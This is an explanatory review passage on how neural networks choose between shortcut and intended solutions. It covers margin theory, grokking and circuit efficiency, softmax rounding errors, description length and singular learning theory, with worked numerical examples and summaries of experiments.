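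Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the noise has enough dimensions for the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in these conditions, and their experiment may not meet them. By the formula above, a shortcut of size 10 and noise of size about 17 make memorizing worthwhile for up to about 73 exceptions, but the training set had about 100. With 1,000 examples in 300 dimensions, the noise directions also overlap, so memorizing takes even larger weights. The max-margin classifier for these data therefore probably relies mainly on the perfect feature, and the trained network was probably still far from that classifier. If so, the shortcut's early lead and the slow approach to the max-margin solution explain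 the result better than the max-margin solution itself.

Puli and colleagues' remedy targets unequal margins. A classifier that uses only the perfect feature gives every example the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut gives ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions, apart from any memorized correction. They proved that in their linear task, with fewer dimensions than examples, only the classifier that ignores the shortcut has exactly equal margins. Their approach, margin control, uses losses that fall as the margin grows up to a point and rise beyond it. One version counts any increase in the score past a threshold as an equal decrease. Another is spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced to prevent gradient starvation.

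They compared four such losses with ordinary training on three datasets. In the third, CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over two seeds.

| Training and tuning | Waterbirds | Celebrity hair colour | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned on the worst group | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
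| Margin control, tuned on the worst group | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary, tuned without group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Margin control, tuned without group labels | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every version improved on ordinary training in every column, though the results come from only two seeds. The bottom half of the table matters most in practice, because developers often don't know which shortcuts their data contain. Puli and colleagues tuned those runs on accuracy averaged over the classes, reasoning that when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, only a model that relies on it can score highest. That reasoning weakens when the feature is imperfect. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can then improve performance on new data from the same source.

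With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs also varied by more than 20 points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The best model came from a run with large values of both, stopped at epoch 13, when ordinary examples and exceptions had similar losses of about 0.4. Puli and colleagues suggest that the unstable training kept the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) makes a related argument about an idealized network with separate parts for the intended solution and the shortcut. When large steps inflate that network's scores, exceptions that it confidently misclassifies produce a growing gradient in the shortcut part.

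### Where margins don't settle the outcome

Margin control works better in these experiments than its theory can fully explain. Lim and colleagues examined what happens as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong. For a linear network, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would produce, and squared error has a shortcut preference of its own. They modelled the data as clusters of points around separate centres, with the ordinary examples in large clusters and the exceptions in small ones. If the centres lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster's direction is

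π / (σ² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets about 13 times the weight of one holding 2.5%. With a variance of 0.01, the ratio is only 1.4.

The two results are compatible because Puli and colleagues assumed a noiseless feature, which makes exactly equal margins possible. With scatter within the clusters, the margins cannot be exactly equal, and the best compromise favours the larger clusters. Controlling margins should therefore help most when the intended feature has little noise.

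Nonlinear networks can also fail to reach the largest margin. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied two-layer networks with very small starting weights on data that a straight boundary can separate. If the dataset contains the mirror image −x of every input x, with the opposite label, though, training almost always finds the global max-margin solution, which here is also the simplest rule, a linear classifier.

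Lyu and colleagues proved that adding just three well-chosen points to any linearly separable dataset is enough to make training converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than a curved boundary could achieve. All three points have the same label. One lies far out in the direction that best separates the classes, and the other two lie close to the boundary on opposite sides of the data. While the weights are still small, the average of the data determines which way the units turn, and the distant point dominates that average. The units then stay aligned with that point, even though a different arrangement would have a larger margin.

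*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for shortcuts. It analyses a two-layer network whose intended rule is exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), but which can also use a linear shortcut. The shortcut competes with the intended feature during training and eventually suppresses it, and it is certain to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. An account based only on the final margins would leave out this competition, which can determine the final margin in a nonlinear network.

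## Weight decay and the late switch from memorizing to generalizing

Gradient descent by itself favours large margins, but it approaches them very slowly. Weight decay explicitly favours small weights by shrinking every weight a little at each step, so a circuit persists only if the gradient keeps rebuilding it. When two circuits fit the training data equally well, the one that needs smaller weights can replace the other, sometimes long after training seems to have finished.

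### Generalization long after memorization

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes small transformers trained to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that gave no hint of its size. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but needed almost a million steps to do as well on the other half, with very little sign of progress before step 100,000. The paper calls this delayed jump "grokking".

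The wait before the network generalizes grows quickly as the training set shrinks. On a task that involved combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the data raised the median wait by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, so weight decay alone cannot explain grokking.

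Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed frequency, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It does the same for b, and uses trigonometric identities to obtain the sine and cosine for a + b. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

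cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is the correct remainder. The network added up such scores for five frequencies, which separates the correct answer more clearly from its neighbours. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything but these frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised it significantly.

Once they knew the frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them earlier in training. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric circuit grew while the training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized answers faded. So most of the generalizing circuit was in place before the test loss fell.

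### Why the cheaper circuit can take over

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the switch. They treat training with weight decay as minimizing

total objective = training loss + (α/2) × squared norm of the weights,

where α is the decay strength. A circuit that already fits the data stops growing where the gain from larger scores balances the penalty on larger weights. Circuit efficiency is the size of the score that a circuit produces for a given norm, and a more efficient circuit balances at a lower total objective.

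For example, suppose that there are two possible answers and that a circuit's squared norm is c times its margin m. Its total objective is

ln(1 + exp(−m)) + αcm/2.

The minimum is where the probability of a wrong answer equals αc/2. With α = 0.001, that probability is 0.005 for a generalizing circuit with c = 10 and 0.006 for a memorizing circuit with c = 12.

| | Generalizing, c = 10 | Memorizing, c = 12 |
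|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5.29 | 5.11 |
| Training loss | 0.0050 nats | 0.0060 nats |
| Weight penalty | 0.0265 | 0.0307 |
| Total objective | 0.0315 | 0.0367 |

The totals differ by about 0.005 nats, and only 0.001 of that comes from the loss itself. This difference is enough to move all the weight to the generalizing circuit, which has the lower penalty. Both circuits give the same answers on the training data, so a unit of score from one can replace a unit from the other without changing the training loss. Each unit moved to the generalizing circuit lowers the penalty by the same 0.001, so the best solution uses none of the memorizing circuit.

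This all-or-nothing result depends on how the score grows with the weights. Let κ be the power for which doubling all of a circuit's weights multiplies its score by 2^κ. Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is at least 2, as in the example, the optimum uses only the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, the optimum is a mixture in which each circuit's share is proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)),

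where P is the norm that the circuit needs for a score of 1. If the two squared norms at that score are 10 and 12, the generalizing circuit supplies 55% of the total at κ = 1, 57% at κ = 1.2 and 97% at κ = 1.9. A linear classifier has κ = 1, which is why the max-margin solution in the earlier linear example mixed the shortcut with the intended feature.

The theorem describes the best solution, which training may not reach. If κ is above 2, the penalty on a very weak circuit exceeds the benefit of strengthening it. Such a circuit shrinks back to zero even if it would have the smaller penalty at full strength.

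Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but not why the switch comes late. According to Varma and colleagues, grokking occurs when three conditions hold: one circuit generalizes while another only memorizes, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. They tested this in a simulation that used two fixed lookup tables as circuits. Each had an adjustable strength equal to the product of two weights, so a circuit that started with a small weight grew slowly, as in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. The test loss fell late when all three conditions held. It never fell when the generalizing circuit needed twice the norm of the memorizing one, and it fell immediately when both circuits learned at the same speed.

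### The critical dataset size

A circuit that has learned modular addition already gets any new training pair right, so its weights need not change. A memorizing circuit has to store the new pair, which requires a larger weight norm. Its efficiency therefore falls as the dataset grows, while the generalizing circuit's efficiency stays the same. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size. Below that size, the memorizing circuit is more efficient, so weight decay works against generalization.

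Suppose the memorizing circuit's c is 0.01 times the number of training examples and the generalizing circuit's c is always 10. The critical size is then 1,000 examples. The decay strength doesn't enter into this comparison, because it multiplies both penalties equally. It does affect the wait. If each circuit's score is a product of two equal weights, so that κ = 2, the memorizing circuit at its balance point leaves just enough gradient to maintain itself. A much weaker generalizing circuit then grows at a relative rate of

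2α × (c of the memorizing circuit / c of the generalizing circuit − 1)

per unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With 1,200 examples and α = 0.001, the rate is 0.0004. At a learning rate of 0.01, growing a hundredfold takes about 1.15 million steps. Doubling α halves the wait, while cutting the dataset to 1,100 examples doubles it. At 1,000 examples the generalizing circuit doesn't grow at all. Measured waiting times rise much more steeply than this as data shrink, and Varma and colleagues leave that unexplained.

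For the background rule in the bird example, the size that matters is the number of mismatched images, since only those need memorizing.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To test the assumption about efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which could only be memorized, and others on enough data that they generalized almost entirely. To reach a given score, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm whatever the dataset's size. Efficiency varied a lot between seeds for both kinds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

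The theory also predicted that a network could lose a general rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113 until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 of the same pairs. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at 100%. They named this ungrokking. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but here the only change was the removal of examples. Accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost the same. Decay strength also made little difference in most of the nine other tasks they tried. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, since few people would have expected either result without it.

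Near the critical dataset size, a mixture of the two circuits should give middling test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. This outcome is possible under the theory but not guaranteed. They ran 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and at least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended this way, including one with 83% test accuracy. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One run with 1,532 examples rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more and then reached 100%, so stopping it at 15 million epochs would have made the mixture look like the final result.

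The same experiments weaken the idea of a single critical size. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples sometimes ended at around 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already generalized fell to that level only with 800 to 1,000 examples. In related runs on small datasets, starting from a generalizing network always led to a lower final training loss than starting from random weights, so training from scratch had missed better solutions. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

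One result seems to contradict the prediction about decay strength. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized when adding modulo 53 with a weight decay of 1, but did with a weight decay of 5. They suspected that memorizing so few pairs, about 840, added so little to the weight penalty that generalizing required stronger decay. In Varma and colleagues' theory, stronger decay can only make generalization happen sooner, so the networks with a decay of 1 may have needed more time. Much longer runs at that setting would show which explanation is right.

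Nanda and colleagues reported that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower on the main task. Their text gives average times of 3,000 epochs at a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0, which would mean the opposite, so the two figures are probably swapped. The time before grokking also varies between runs, for reasons that remain unclear. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 small networks to add modulo 53, and only 168 grokked. A measure that combines training loss with model complexity, related to description length, only weakly predicted how long they took.

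### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm increased, which a theory based on shrinking weights can't explain. They attribute grokking to a switch from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the network fits the data by recombining internal features that hardly move from their random starting values, while in rich training the features adapt to the task. Grokking occurs if the network first fits the data lazily, with features poorly suited to the task, and later learns better ones.

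Kumar and colleagues could control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant makes training lazier, because tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. Larger constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues use this result to reinterpret *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which attributed grokking to the size of the weights and induced it on images, language and molecules. On this view, the weight norm matters only indirectly, because large starting weights also make training lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

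The two theories are largely compatible, because lazy training is one possible reason a network learns the generalizing circuit slowly. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking can result from large starting weights combined with small weight decay. Training first reaches an overfitted solution, and a different bias then corrects it. The paper also argues that the slow growth of margins could provide the later bias, though perhaps with a less sharp transition. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes a quick fit followed by a slow drift among solutions with zero training loss. Varma and colleagues had also suggested that implicit regularization might have the same effect as weight decay when there is none.

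Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. They also induced it by adding input dimensions with spurious information. This suggests that circuits are one case of a broader pattern, in which a model first reduces its errors and later its complexity.

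### Rounding errors

Nanda and colleagues' network didn't generalize without weight decay, though it should eventually have done so if gradient descent favours large margins on its own. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced such failures on these tasks to softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Its denominator is 1 + exp(−m), where m is the margin. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this sum rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The computed loss is then zero, and the correct answer's score receives no gradient.

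Networks reach this point by scaling up all their weights. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network got every training answer right, the gradient soon mostly scaled up the weights, which doesn't change the answers. They tried two remedies. When they replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked on three standard tasks without regularization, even though their weight norms rose. When they removed the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 steps, without overfitting first. They think weight decay helps mainly because it counteracts this rescaling and prevents the rounding errors.

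In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) removed the rounding error without changing the loss function. In one task without weight decay, test accuracy with the standard code rose to 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margins reached the rounding limit. With the corrected code, it kept rising to 85%. In another task with weight decay, the correction raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100% and made grokking faster on all five seeds. On the first task, adding weight decay to the corrected code raised test accuracy to 100%. The runs with and without weight decay also differed in another optimizer setting, but the result suggests that weight decay does more than prevent rounding errors.

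Rounding errors also don't seem to explain ungrokking. Varma and colleagues computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, where the rounding limit is a margin of about 36.7, and when the dataset became small enough, their networks lost a rule they had already learned. A shift from lazy to rich training doesn't predict this either, since those networks had already learned good features. Circuit efficiency does predict it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still credits the theory with predicting both ungrokking and semi-grokking. Most plausibly, efficiency explains which solution weight decay favours, while laziness and rounding affect whether and how quickly the network reaches it.

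Barron and colleagues' analysis also changes the scale of the worked example. Most of these experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and applies weight decay separately. Near the end of training, a decay setting of 1 acts like an α of about 10⁻⁸, because the optimizer adds a constant of that size to the divisor. With c = 10 and c = 12, the total objectives would differ by about 0.0000002 nats. Differences this small can still determine the result because AdamW rescales its steps.

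### Language model pretraining

Grokking on these small tasks depends on repeated data. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new examples generated at every step, training and test loss fell together. With a fixed set of 700 examples, the network grokked. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of which appears rarely, so it is harder to separate examples a model has memorized from examples it has never seen.

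*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay in models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights. It splits test items for five kinds of grammatical rule by whether their phrases occurred in the training text. Handling the familiar phrases long before the others would resemble grokking, but it would not prove that a more efficient circuit had replaced a memorizing one. As the paper acknowledges, a model that has never seen a phrase may have seen the rule in thousands of other sentences. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) proposes a way to monitor the change from memorization to generalization without test data.

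Varma and colleagues expected circuit efficiency to matter in realistic models, but with less clear-cut results. In modular addition, one group of circuits is efficient but learned slowly, another is inefficient but learned quickly, and there is nothing in between, which is why the switch is so sharp. A language model uses many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. None of them predicts all of the training text correctly, so comparing their norms at equal scores is no longer precisely defined.

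## How much data pays for a more complex solution

Comparing circuits by the size of their weights works when both fit the training data equally well. If one is simpler and the other predicts better, complexity and loss need a common unit. Description length measures both in bits, which gives the most direct answer to how large the loss gap must be to favor the more complex solution.

### The description-length rule

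Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting the labels, and then whatever the rule leaves uncertain. With an efficient code, a label to which the rule gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. This is the cross-entropy loss in bits instead of nats, so the whole message has length

bits to describe the rule + N × average loss in bits.

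The minimum description length principle is to prefer the rule that makes this total shortest. Describing the rule is a one-time cost, while the benefit of better predictions grows with each example. A more complex rule with a lower loss therefore wins when

N > extra bits of description / bits saved per example.

If the bird rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the background rule and saves 0.05 bits per image (about 0.035 nats), the threshold is 5,000/0.05 = 100,000 images. The background rule's total is 2,500 bits shorter with 50,000 images, but the bird rule's total is 5,000 bits shorter with 200,000. Given enough images, any positive gap outweighs the extra description length, provided that the gap stays the same as the dataset grows.

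When the gap comes entirely from exceptions to the shortcut, their share of the data determines the threshold. The table is again for a bird rule that takes 5,000 extra bits.

| Exceptions to the shortcut | Loss gap | Images needed | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits (0.33 nats) | 10,700 | 1,070 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits (0.056 nats) | 61,900 | 620 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 bits (0.0079 nats) | 438,000 | 440 |

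Each exception adds more to the background rule's loss when exceptions are rare, because the rule then assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. But a dataset must be much larger to contain enough of them.

In Waterbirds, the total gap is about 1,170 bits, so the bird rule wins only if its description is no more than 1,170 bits longer, roughly the size of 37 weights at 32-bit precision. Giving the background rule a list of exceptions doesn't help it much, because specifying which 56 of the 3,554 land scenes and which 184 of the 1,241 water scenes break the rule takes about 1,160 bits, almost as many as the list saves in loss. In the margin comparison, by contrast, a network could memorize an exception very easily if the image contained enough detail unique to it.

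### A test with coloured digits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks change solutions at the dataset sizes that this rule predicts. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher, with the digit's shape as the intended feature. The images came from two groups. In one, red meant a high digit and green a low one, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some versions of the task also added a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge of the image. Each group had its own bank of random watermark patterns, so a network that memorized all the patterns could tell which group an image came from and read the label from the colour.

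In their first experiment, Marty and colleagues used no watermark and drew 75% of the images from one group. Colour alone therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit always did, which gives a loss gap of 0.56 nats. They expected networks to use colour when data were scarce and the digit when data were plentiful.

To predict where the change would happen, they needed the description length of each rule. No program can compute the shortest possible description in general, so they estimated it by prequential coding. This method trains a network on the first few examples, uses it to predict the next block, retrains it on everything so far and repeats. The early predictions are poor, and the extra loss they cause measures how much information the network still had to absorb:

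description length ≈ sum over examples of (loss of the network trained on earlier examples − loss of the final network).

For example, if the loss is 0.5 bits above its final level for the first 1,000 examples and 0.1 bits above it for the next 5,000, the description length is 1,000 bits. In this sense, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each feature separately, using data in which they had randomly shuffled the other features. They also included half-learned versions of each rule, such as one that uses only the rough outline of a digit.

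They then trained networks with two hidden layers on ordinary datasets of many sizes. To find out which features a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The observed switch point was the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Across settings with varying amounts of noise and numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less reliable, networks switched to the digit at a smaller dataset size, as the rule predicts.

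Some agreement between the prediction and the observation is expected, because both come from the same kind of network learning the same features. Still, the predictions used only networks that learned each feature alone, and they were accurate for networks that could learn either. The experiment covers only small networks on simple images, and with noise-free digits the settings correspond to gaps of roughly 0.1 to 0.56 nats. It can't show whether the rule works for gaps of a hundredth of a nat, where a learned shortcut weakens the training signal far more. Training also stopped once three epochs had passed without enough improvement, which is too early to detect a late switch like those in grokking.

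In the theory, the best rule uses colour up to the threshold and ignores it beyond that. The networks switched gradually, using both features over a range of dataset sizes around the threshold. Marty and colleagues attribute this to mixed rules, which they did not include among their candidates.

Chou and Hoang's results don't fit the description-length rule. Over their 16,384 training examples, the true rule can save 16,384 bits of loss compared with a shortcut that is right half the time, but only about 7,700 compared with one that is right 90% of the time. The true rule is equally complex in both cases, so networks should learn it at least as easily when the shortcut is useless. Yet the two-layer, two-head networks learned it far more often with the reliable shortcut. The description-length rule doesn't account for how learning one solution affects learning the other.

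### When more data favours the wrong solution

In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues made the intended solution worse at predicting the training labels than a more complex alternative. They took equal numbers of images from the two groups, so colour alone was useless, and flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit matched the label 85% of the time. Each group had 50 watermark patterns. A network that combined colour and watermark could predict every label, including the flipped ones. The loss gap was therefore −0.42 nats, or −0.61 bits.

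The digit rule was simpler this time, which favored it on small datasets. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate sizes and shifted to the watermark as the dataset grew. Suppose learning the 100 patterns takes 6,100 more bits than learning the digits. The digit rule then wins up to 6,100/0.61 = 10,000 images. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, it would win up to about 21,000. In the experiment, using more patterns also raised the threshold because the network had more to memorize.

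There can thus be two thresholds for the amount of data. A network learns a simple shortcut below the first and a complex but unreliable rule above the second. Real data could easily contain such complex rules. For example, if doctors at one hospital tend to make the same labelling mistakes, a network that recognizes the hospital can predict their labels better than one that reads every X-ray correctly. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of data can guard against this, but that would be hard in practice because a developer would have to know both thresholds.

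They also suggest that pretraining reduces the amount of data needed to learn the intended solution, because a pretrained network already encodes part of that solution. But pretraining could do the same for a complex unintended rule.

### The free-energy formula

Bayesian inference leads to a similar trade-off, with a measure of complexity that comes from the geometry of the loss. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. It multiplies this by the probability that those weights give to the training labels, which is exp(−nL) for n examples with average loss L. Rescaling the result gives the posterior. A solution corresponds to a region of similar weight settings, so its posterior probability depends on the region's size as well as its loss.

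The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out this dependence for models such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight in the posterior before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy wins. Leaving out smaller terms, Watanabe's formula is

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient. To define λ, take all the weights in the region whose loss is within ε of the lowest. As ε shrinks, their volume falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With n examples, the data can barely distinguish weights whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume that counts is therefore about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n.

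*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives simple examples. The loss w², with one weight, has λ = 1/2, and an ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. The loss a²b² has two weights but also has λ = 1/2, because it is zero whenever either weight is zero. Changing one weight while the other is zero doesn't change the loss, so this flat direction adds nothing to the complexity. The number of weights in a network can therefore greatly overstate its complexity as measured by λ.

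A more complex solution with a lower loss has the lower free energy when

n × loss gap > difference in λ × ln n.

For a gap of 0.01 nats and a difference of 50 in λ, n/ln n must exceed 5,000, which happens at about n = 55,000. The total loss advantage and the complexity penalty are then both about 545 nats. Halving the gap slightly more than doubles the threshold, to about 117,000, because the complexity penalty also grows with n. With no gap, the learning coefficient alone determines which solution the posterior favours, as *Patterning* (2026) points out.

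In this example, the odds go from 99 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution to 99 to 1 against it as the dataset grows from about 54,000 to 55,000 examples. But the threshold is less certain than this narrow range suggests. The formula omits a constant for each region, and a constant of 100 nats against the complex solution would move the threshold to about 65,000. The gap also varies between datasets. If it comes from exceptions that make up 0.13% of the data, a sample of 55,000 contains about 72 of them, give or take 8. Each adds about 6.6 nats to the total gap, so chance alone moves the threshold by about 6,000 examples in either direction.

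*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tests the formula in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. It represents each input by an arrow in the plane, and in its typical solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out. The hexagon has a lower loss but a higher learning coefficient, 8.5 compared with 7 for the pentagon. Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch from pentagons to hexagons near n = 600. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, the switch appeared between 600 and 700.

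### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point and never compares the volumes of different regions. Researchers disagree about whether it still tends to find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours.

The best evidence that training finds solutions about as often as their Bayesian probability predicts comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). They trained a million copies of a network to separate odd from even handwritten digits, each from different random weights, and recorded how each copy classified 100 test images. About 10³⁰ patterns of answers are possible. For the patterns that turned up most often, the frequency was usually within a factor of ten of the Bayesian probability, which they estimated from the theory of very wide networks. Training and the Bayesian estimate both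 produced 913 of the same patterns, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and almost all of the Bayesian probability. Experiments with other optimizers, film reviews and pictures of clothing gave broadly similar results.

However, the experiments compared only patterns with zero training errors, and most runs stopped as soon as the network reached zero errors. So they show which of many equally accurate solutions a network tends to learn, but not whether a lower loss can make up for greater complexity. A factor of ten, or 2.3 nats, would move the threshold of 55,000 examples by only about 250, but it could easily reverse odds of three to one between two nearly tied solutions.

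*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, varied the amount of data used to train networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. It measured a function's complexity by how far a standard method could compress its list of 128 answers. With standard random weights, the probability that a network computes a given function roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. So a function that is 10 bits simpler than the true one but wrong on 10% of inputs loses its advantage after about 66 examples, as in the description-length rule.

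Mingard and colleagues combined these two factors to predict how complex the learned functions would be. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent, for three target functions and several training set sizes. They also worked for networks with much larger starting weights, which are less biased toward simple functions. This comes closer to testing the trade-off, although it again covers only functions that make no training errors. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent probably adds biases of its own, especially when it learns new features.

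Gradient noise may be one reason for the resemblance. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around a minimum instead of settling. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with the right settings, they visit different places about as often as samples from a posterior would. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this requires noise that is constant and equally strong in all directions, which is a strong condition. The weights then sample a posterior at some temperature T, in which exp(−nL/T) replaces exp(−nL). A temperature of 2 halves the effective number of examples, so the threshold in the example above rises from about 55,000 to 109,000. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives a temperature that depends on the learning rate, the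 batch size and the amount of data. If this account is right, the loss gap that a complex solution needs depends partly on the training settings.

But real gradient noise isn't constant, and it can vanish where the theory's predictions most depend on it. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a 2024 post, shows this in models with only one or two weights. One model has two minima with equal loss. Near one, the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance, and near the other, as the sixth power. The sixth-power minimum is flatter and has the lower learning coefficient, so the posterior concentrates there as data increase. Runs of gradient descent that started near the fourth-power minimum never left it.

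With two weights, the result depended on how steeply the loss rose around a line of perfect solutions. When the loss rose as the square of the distance from the line, noise kept pushing the weights off it, and the slope then carried them towards the simplest solution. When the loss rose as the fourth power of the distance, both the gradient and the noise were zero on the line, and the runs got stuck there. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) does find a pull towards simpler solutions when random noise is added to gradient descent, but ordinary training lacks this added noise, which can free stuck weights.

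The same problem appears in Chen and colleagues' toy network, where there is a real loss gap. They trained it by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, but they never saw a run change from a pentagon to a hexagon. Some runs moved instead to a variant of the pentagon with the same learning coefficient as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.062 compared with 0.048). No trade-off between loss and complexity would favour this variant over the hexagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier of higher loss may separate the pentagon from the hexagon, or that the change is too improbable at each step to appear in a normal run. They propose a weaker connection, in which each change of solution during training corresponds to a Bayesian switch, but not every Bayesian switch happens in training. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the changes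 they observed and was inconclusive for those two.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) tried to account for such obstacles mathematically in *Almost Bayesian*. In their theory, the weights move through the low-loss regions like a fluid through porous rock, and narrow passages slow them down. The final distribution of the weights is a Bayesian posterior adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. They tested this on small networks that separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. Gradient descent favoured one cluster of solutions more strongly than the posterior did. After the posterior was adjusted, the two distributions almost matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009 (zero means identical).

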